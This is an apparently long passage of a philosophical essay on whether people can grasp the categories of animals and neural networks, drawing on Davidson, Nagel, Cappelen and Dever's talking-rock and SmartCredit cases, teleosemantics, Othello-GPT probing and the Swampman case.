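Knowing a category and predicting behaviour are different abilities. We might know exactly which moving strips a toad treats as prey and still predict its behaviour wrongly in the mating season, when toads hardly hunt. And someone with a graph of the toad's responses could predict its behaviour by looking up each strip's length and width, without learning to see which strips belong together.

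According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the computer scientist Donald Michie distinguished in 1988 between weak learning systems, which only get better at prediction, and ultra-strong ones, which also communicate what they have learned to people well enough that they can use it correctly. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) adds that people who receive the explanation should do better on new cases than people who study the examples by themselves. That study tried to teach people how to choose informative examples to learn from. Participants practised on electrical circuits, then took tests in two related fields. According to the paper's full title, explanations generated by a language model "do not yet suffice" for teaching this skill.

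The comparison with self-study would also improve the chess experiment. Grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's solutions should do better on new puzzles than grandmasters who studied the same positions for the same time without them.

A category that one expert has learned may disappear with that expert. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that for a machine's strategy to become part of human culture, people must recognise that it is better, learn it from one another and pass it on. AlphaFold has not met these conditions. Scientists use its predictions of protein shapes, but according to the paper they have not yet gained new intuitions about proteins from it. They have to keep consulting it, as people do with the machine with the red light.

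Grasping the principle is the most demanding test, and may be too demanding. Most of us recognise friends by their voices without being able to say how. If someone sorted new cases as reliably as we recognise those voices, including cases designed to separate rival principles, it would be odd to say that they hadn't learned the category, though they would have no way of teaching it without examples.

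### Testing this with an animal

We can test whether we have understood a pigeon's category by checking whether we agree with the bird about new cases. The experiments with photographs of trees trained pigeons to use a human category, which this test would have to avoid. Experimenters could reward a pigeon for pecking at a few pictures and not at a few others, then show it several hundred new pictures without any reward. The way it extended the training to these pictures would be partly its own. People would study half of its choices and predict the other half. A second group would do the same with the studied choices shuffled, to show how well people could predict without information about the bird.

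A perfect score would be impossible, because the bird itself would be inconsistent. Suppose it made the same choice on 82% of the pictures when it saw them again. If its lapses were random and equally common for all pictures, it would follow its category 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Someone who knew the category perfectly would then match about 90% of its choices, so a score of 85% would be very good.

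The same experiment tests whether people can predict the bird's behaviour, but only while it is hungry and looking at a screen. To test whether people have grasped the principle, the experimenters would have to ask them to state it, then make pictures for which that principle and its alternatives predict different responses. If people thought the bird was responding to long curved edges, the experimenters could straighten the edges and change nothing else. This could rule out many principles, though some that nobody had thought of would always remain.

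A discrimination experiment, which rewards the bird for telling two pictures apart, could provide further evidence. If the bird puts both pictures in the same category, it should take longer to learn the difference than if it puts them in different ones. The pairs would have to differ equally in other respects, such as brightness, because larger differences there could also make some pairs faster to learn.

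A transfer experiment would test whether the bird treats the pictures as a group. The experimenters would train it to respond to a few of them in a new way, for instance by pecking a key on the left. People who thought they had learned the category would then predict which of the other pictures would make the bird peck that key without further training. If the bird pecked it for those pictures and not for the rest, that would be good evidence that these people had learned the bird's category, even if none of them could say what the pictures had in common.

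## Could a content be so foreign that it no longer counts as content?

When we test which category a pigeon is using, we assume that it has one. That is safe for a bird that sorts pictures consistently, but not for the map-making system that Cappelen and Dever imagine, whose maps nobody can read or even recognise as maps. Denying content to every system we can't translate would rule out the strangest contents by definition. But if we drop translation as a requirement, we need another reason to deny that a stone has content.

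### Davidson on conceptual schemes

Some philosophers and linguists have suggested that people in different cultures or periods have different conceptual schemes, systems of categories too different to translate between. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this idea makes no sense. He pointed out that its proponents explained their supposed examples in ordinary English. Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, thought that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

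Davidson treats two people as sharing a conceptual scheme if someone could translate between their languages. Translation fails completely if we can't translate any significant range of sentences, and partially if we can translate some but not others.

A quick argument that translation can't fail completely is that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson thinks this conclusion is true but needs further argument, because otherwise we have merely decided to call nothing a language unless we can translate it. He also considers a possible counterexample, in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything, since we would have only our own translation of what they told us,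 and we might start to doubt that.

In his main argument, he considers what else could make something a language. People who believe in different schemes usually say that a scheme either organises the world (or experience) or fits it. We organise a closet by arranging the things in it, and someone told to organise the closet itself, and not the shoes and shirts, would be bewildered. A language likewise can organise the world only by dealing with the things in it. To recognise that it does so, we have to pick out many of the same things, and then we can start translating.

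As for fitting the world, Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. A foreign scheme would then be one that was "largely true but not translatable". He thinks we can't understand this description, because we can't separate truth from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. A theory of truth for German, stated in English, must imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the German sentence.

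This is the weakest step in the argument. Tarski's test applies to theories of truth that we can state, and we can't state the correctness condition of a sentence we can't translate. The sentence may still have one. An English speaker in 1600 couldn't have stated the correctness condition of "Electrons have spin" either. Davidson could reply that this speaker might have learned the physics. But then his argument allows for contents that nobody can express yet, and depends on our being able to learn any content there is.

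Davidson accepts that translation can fail partially. One language may have a predicate with no equivalent in extension in another, and we can understand this because both languages deal with the same objects and we can translate most of the rest. Nearly all the cases discussed so far require only partial failure. The toad's detector responds to strips that we can measure, and AlphaZero's concepts apply to positions on an ordinary chessboard. Only something like the map-making system would require complete failure.

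Davidson argues that even a partial failure of translation doesn't prove that others have different concepts. A ketch and a yawl are two-masted sailing boats that differ mainly in the position of the smaller mast. If your companion calls a passing ketch a yawl, he may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. If he has a good view of the boat, the second explanation is more plausible. We can interpret people only by assuming that they are right about most things. Davidson holds that no general principle or evidence can force us to treat a disagreement as a difference in concepts rather than beliefs.

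When a toad snaps at cardboard, we again have to choose between saying that it made a mistake and saying that its category differs from ours. But Davidson's interpreter starts only from the sentences a speaker accepts as true, whereas a biologist can also damage part of the toad's brain, and a programmer can change any signal in a network. Such experiments can reveal which property a system responds to, even if they don't settle which responses are mistakes.

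### Truths that some people can never grasp

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) explains that Nagel took Davidson's position to imply that people like us could in principle conceive of everything that exists. Nagel compares us with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and will never understand some things that we can. Other beings might be as far above us as we are above these people, and understand things that we never could.

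Edward objects that Nagel's argument only explains why it is natural to think that some things are beyond us. Davidson had reasons for departing from the natural view, and Nagel doesn't answer them. Edward compares Nagel's argument to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

Nagel's example also counts against the argument that every truth must be expressible in terms we could learn. Suppose one of the people with a mental age of nine claimed this about himself and others like him. We know he would be wrong. If he used the same argument that we use about ourselves, it must contain a mistake, even if we can't yet find it. However, these people share much of our language, including words for dogs, houses and small numbers. The example therefore shows that translation can fail partially and permanently, but not that it can fail completely.

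It also doesn't show how we would recognise such a content. We can tell what people with a mental age of nine are missing because we understand it ourselves. With AlphaZero, our evidence is indirect. It beats every human player, so it must be doing something that we can't, but we can tell this only because the same things count as winning for it and for us.

Edward adds that something may be beyond our understanding even if we have all the words for it. In Edward's note *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The adults show on the board that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. Their explanation uses only ideas that the child has, such as "king" and "move". The child can follow a justification for checkmate in two moves, but the one for four moves is too long for the child ever to follow. Davidson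 could therefore hold that our language can express every truth and still accept that we would never understand some of them.

We are often in this child's position with neural networks. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. It has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 weighted connections, and its input is a list of about 100,000 numbers. Someone could use arithmetic alone to write down exactly which lists produce a score of 550. We understand adding and multiplying, but nobody could keep track of the whole calculation. So we may have the words to describe how a network groups things even when we can't grasp the grouping.

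### What if there is nothing to interpret?

Cappelen and Dever point out that a system might sort things intelligently by categories that match none of ours. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that interpretation always produces a translation. But we would still know which objects the system was sorting, so Davidson could treat the case as a partial failure of translation.

Their other reply was that a data-mining program may have no beliefs or desires to interpret. Davidson works out speakers' beliefs and the meanings of their sentences together, so his method would fail on such a program even if its categories matched ours exactly. But the "7" on a pocket calculator's display means seven even though the calculator has no beliefs, so a lack of beliefs doesn't rule out content.

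Davidson could answer that the display means seven only because people use it that way. Cappelen and Dever partly agree, suggesting that we might interpret AI systems through their relations to us, as tools that serve our desires. But if a system can have content without beliefs and desires, our failure to interpret it as a believer doesn't show that it lacks content. We then need another way to decide when a claim about content is absurd.

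### The talking rock

Cappelen and Dever imagine that Alex claims his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, belongs to no community with linguistic conventions, and isn't connected to earlier speakers by a chain of uses. Alex replies that these are theories about people, and that what a rock says depends on where its quartz crystals are. He says this rock counts as saying that it's snowing because of the cluster at the upper left.

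A metasemantics is an account of what gives a word or state its content. Cappelen and Dever think that even the human metasemantics could have been different, so Beth can't reject Alex's merely because it's unlike ours. "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle partly because we care about who stood at the beginning of the chain of people using the name. If we had used the name for whoever best fitted our descriptions of him, its reference would have depended on those descriptions instead. So Alex may propose a different metasemantics for rocks, but he has to explain why the facts he mentions determine a content rather than something that isn't content.

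Cappelen and Dever compare this with explaining what makes something a recession. For our economy, we might mention unemployment and stagnant wages. Creatures without banks or jobs could still have a recession, which might consist in changes to how they barter. But it couldn't consist in their all needing haircuts, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth, and needing a haircut has nothing to do with how much anyone produces or trades.

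If content consists of truth conditions, Alex's metasemantics fails for the same reason. Human responses can help to explain why a sentence is true in some situations and false in others because they vary with the situation, but the crystals stay where they are whether or not it's snowing.

A less absurd proposal concerns GPT-3, an early large language model trained largely on web pages from an archive called Common Crawl. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the archive's method of extracting text might help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". The method certainly affected what GPT-3 learned, but so did the computers it was trained on, and nobody would say that their wiring determines what the sentence means. A defender of the proposal would have to explain why the extraction method matters to content when the wiring doesn't.

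This way of testing a metasemantics assumes that we know what kind of thing content is. If a system's contents have no truth conditions, we can't ask whether the proposed facts would explain them. Cappelen and Dever then suggest asking what contents are for. For example, we use names to pass on information about distant people and things that we know imperfectly. A name does this better if it refers to the person at the start of the chain of speakers who passed it on, even if some of our descriptions of that person are false. This explains why the chain determines what a name refers to.

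### An AI that guides the economy

To show how this could work for a machine, Cappelen and Dever imagine an obscure AI system that helps guide the world economy. Someone tells us that the content of each output is a probability distribution over sets of strategies for playing certain games. As evidence, we learn that the system plays simulated games, both internally and with other AI systems, and that major stock indices typically react to its outputs in certain ways.

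Even if these facts connect each output with a particular distribution, we could still ask why the distribution is the output's *content*. Cappelen and Dever answer that contents let us assess how rationally something acts and moves from one internal state to the next. The economic AI doesn't act or update beliefs as people do, but we know from its design that we should judge it by how well it guides the economy and arranges its internal states to spot opportunities. If treating the distributions as contents makes the best sense of the system by these standards, we have a reason to call them contents.

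Suppose an output assigns 70% to strategies that begin by raising interest rates and 30% to strategies that keep them steady. If raising rates harms the economy in most of the simulated games, the output was poor. Unlike the theory about quartz, the proposal therefore lets us distinguish better outputs from worse ones.

But other proposals would do this too. The output might be a recommendation to raise interest rates, held with moderate confidence, and we could judge it by the same results. Or it might be a forecast of how the stock indices will move. If the economy prospered while the indices fell, the output might have guided policy well despite being a bad forecast. The system's purpose gives us a reason to reject the forecast proposal, but not to choose between the recommendation and the distribution.

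The purpose also comes from people. We judge the system by its effect on the economy because its designers built it for that. Suppose a shipping company found the outputs useful for scheduling container ships, and everyone began to use the system for this instead. It would seem natural to judge the outputs by whether the ships arrived on time, although nothing inside the system had changed. Dennett's vending machine in Panama raised the same difficulty. This would probably not trouble Cappelen and Dever, who have suggested elsewhere that the knowledge relevant to an AI system's content might belong to the people who use its output.

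So appealing to what contents are for gives us a good reason to reject the talking rock, but any content it gives the economic AI depends on us. That's no objection if the system is a tool, since what a clock's hands represent also depends on how people use clocks. It's a more serious problem for a system that doesn't serve anyone, such as the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which Cappelen and Dever mention as an example of a creature with no obvious goals like ours.

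Our idea of what contents are for comes from creatures that perceive things, keep track of particular objects and exchange information. Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we couldn't understand it. Cappelen and Dever are more hopeful, because lions are like us in many of these respects. AI systems may have no appetites or fears, but people built them to make distinctions we care about, such as the one between malignant and benign tumours.

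If a system had nothing like action or the use of evidence, Cappelen and Dever would ask what purpose these serve and look for something else that serves it. They see no limit to how often we might have to repeat this step, though they accept that we might eventually conclude that the system has no contents.

Going further up in this way helps only if we find something the system has in common with us. At a minimum, the system would have to be able to succeed or fail at something, and its states would have to help determine which happens. If we couldn't find even this in the ocean, we would have no more reason to call its states contents than Alex has to make his claim about his rock.

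### Can training replace natural selection?

According to teleosemantics, a system can have purposes that don't depend on what people now want from it. On this view, the toad's detector gets its content from what helped earlier toads survive. A trained network has no such ancestors, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the same role because it keeps the weights that reduce the network's errors.

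They acknowledge that mutations are random, while a training program calculates which way to adjust each weight. They don't think this matters, because both processes give us a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They don't discuss another difference, which is that natural selection preserves a trait because it has already helped, while training changes a weight because a calculation predicts that the change will help. But training continues for many steps and tends to reverse changes that make later errors worse. The final weights are therefore there partly because of what they did, which seems to be what teleosemantics requires.

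It is harder to say what training selects for. SmartCredit's programmers trained it on millions of old cases that human credit assessors had scored, adjusting its weights to bring its scores closer to theirs. Suppose the assessors had always marked down applicants from one district, although people there repaid their loans as reliably as anyone else. A network that learned to do the same would be right about those applicants if its scores represent what an assessor would say, but wrong if they represent how likely someone is to repay. The bank takes the score to represent the likelihood of repayment, but training rewarded agreement with the assessors, so on a strict reading of the training history, the score represents what an assessor would say.

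Language models raise a similar problem, because their initial training rewards them for predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers trained a second program, known as a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity to match a board with one square changed, the model's predictions of the next move changed too.

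This is good evidence that training favoured internal states that keep track of the board. The model couldn't reliably predict legal moves without something like this, because there are far too many possible games to memorise. But the lists of moves determine the position, so no physical board need ever have existed. A state might represent that a certain square is black, or only a fact about which moves the list contains. In a correct list of moves, these are either both true or both false. As with the toad's image of a worm, we can't tell from training alone which stage of the process the state represents.

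### The right weights by accident

Teleosemantics makes content depend on a system's history, so two systems that are now exactly alike can differ in content. In 1987, Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of a human being. This "Swampman" behaves like a person, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped his states. Landau and Keren discuss the case because it raises the question of whether an artificial system needs the right history to have content, or only the right organisation.

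A computer could in principle produce a Swampman. Suppose a program fills a network with random weights, and they happen to match SmartCredit's exactly. If each of the 150,000 weights could take only ten values, the chance of this would be 1 in 10^150,000, so it will never happen. But if it did, the accidental network would also give Lucie a score of 550, and a researcher who examined both networks would find no difference. According to a version of teleosemantics that relies only on past selection, the score would have content in SmartCredit but not in the accidental network.

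Ordinary copies don't have this problem. A copy of a trained network has its weights because they worked in the original, much as a young toad has its detector because similar ones worked in its ancestors.

Landau and Keren favour an answer by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. They can acquire content once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from what succeeds and fails. For Shea, the relevant functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution. The accidental network might also acquire content if it kept learning. Even if its weights stayed fixed, a bank might test it and keep it because it worked, which could count as a kind of design.

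Some people will still find it odd that the thousandth score has content when the first had none. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that content is supposed to explain why a system succeeds, and that the accidental network's first success was luck. This reply is reasonable, but it makes history matter in practice. If someone publishes a network's weights without any record of its training, researchers could know everything about how it works now and still lack some of the evidence about what its states represent.

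Evidence that several networks have similar internal structure doesn't fill this gap. Landau and Keren argue that such similarity can't explain why a state represents one thing rather than another, or determine when it is in error. Two copies of SmartCredit trained by the same prejudiced assessors could agree perfectly and both be wrong. Landau and Keren propose that researchers identify the states that carry content, explain how these states contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace how other parts of the network use them. They also question whether it makes sense to ask what a state represents without specifying a task.

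This suggests how a network could have foreign contents even though people choose its task. In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie points to a unit in the middle of SmartCredit and asks what its output, 13,483, means. The bank tells her it means nothing by itself. To check this, researchers could raise the unit's output for many applicants and see how the later layers respond. Suppose a higher output always lowered the score, and the applicants who normally produced one were less likely to repay, but nobody could find anything else they had in common. The unit would then be a good candidate for having a content that matches no human category. The bank's purpose would give us a reason to call some of the unit's responses mistakes, but no one at the bank would have chosen how the unit groups people. If raising the output had unrelated effects on different applicants, the bank's answer to Lucie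 would look more plausible.
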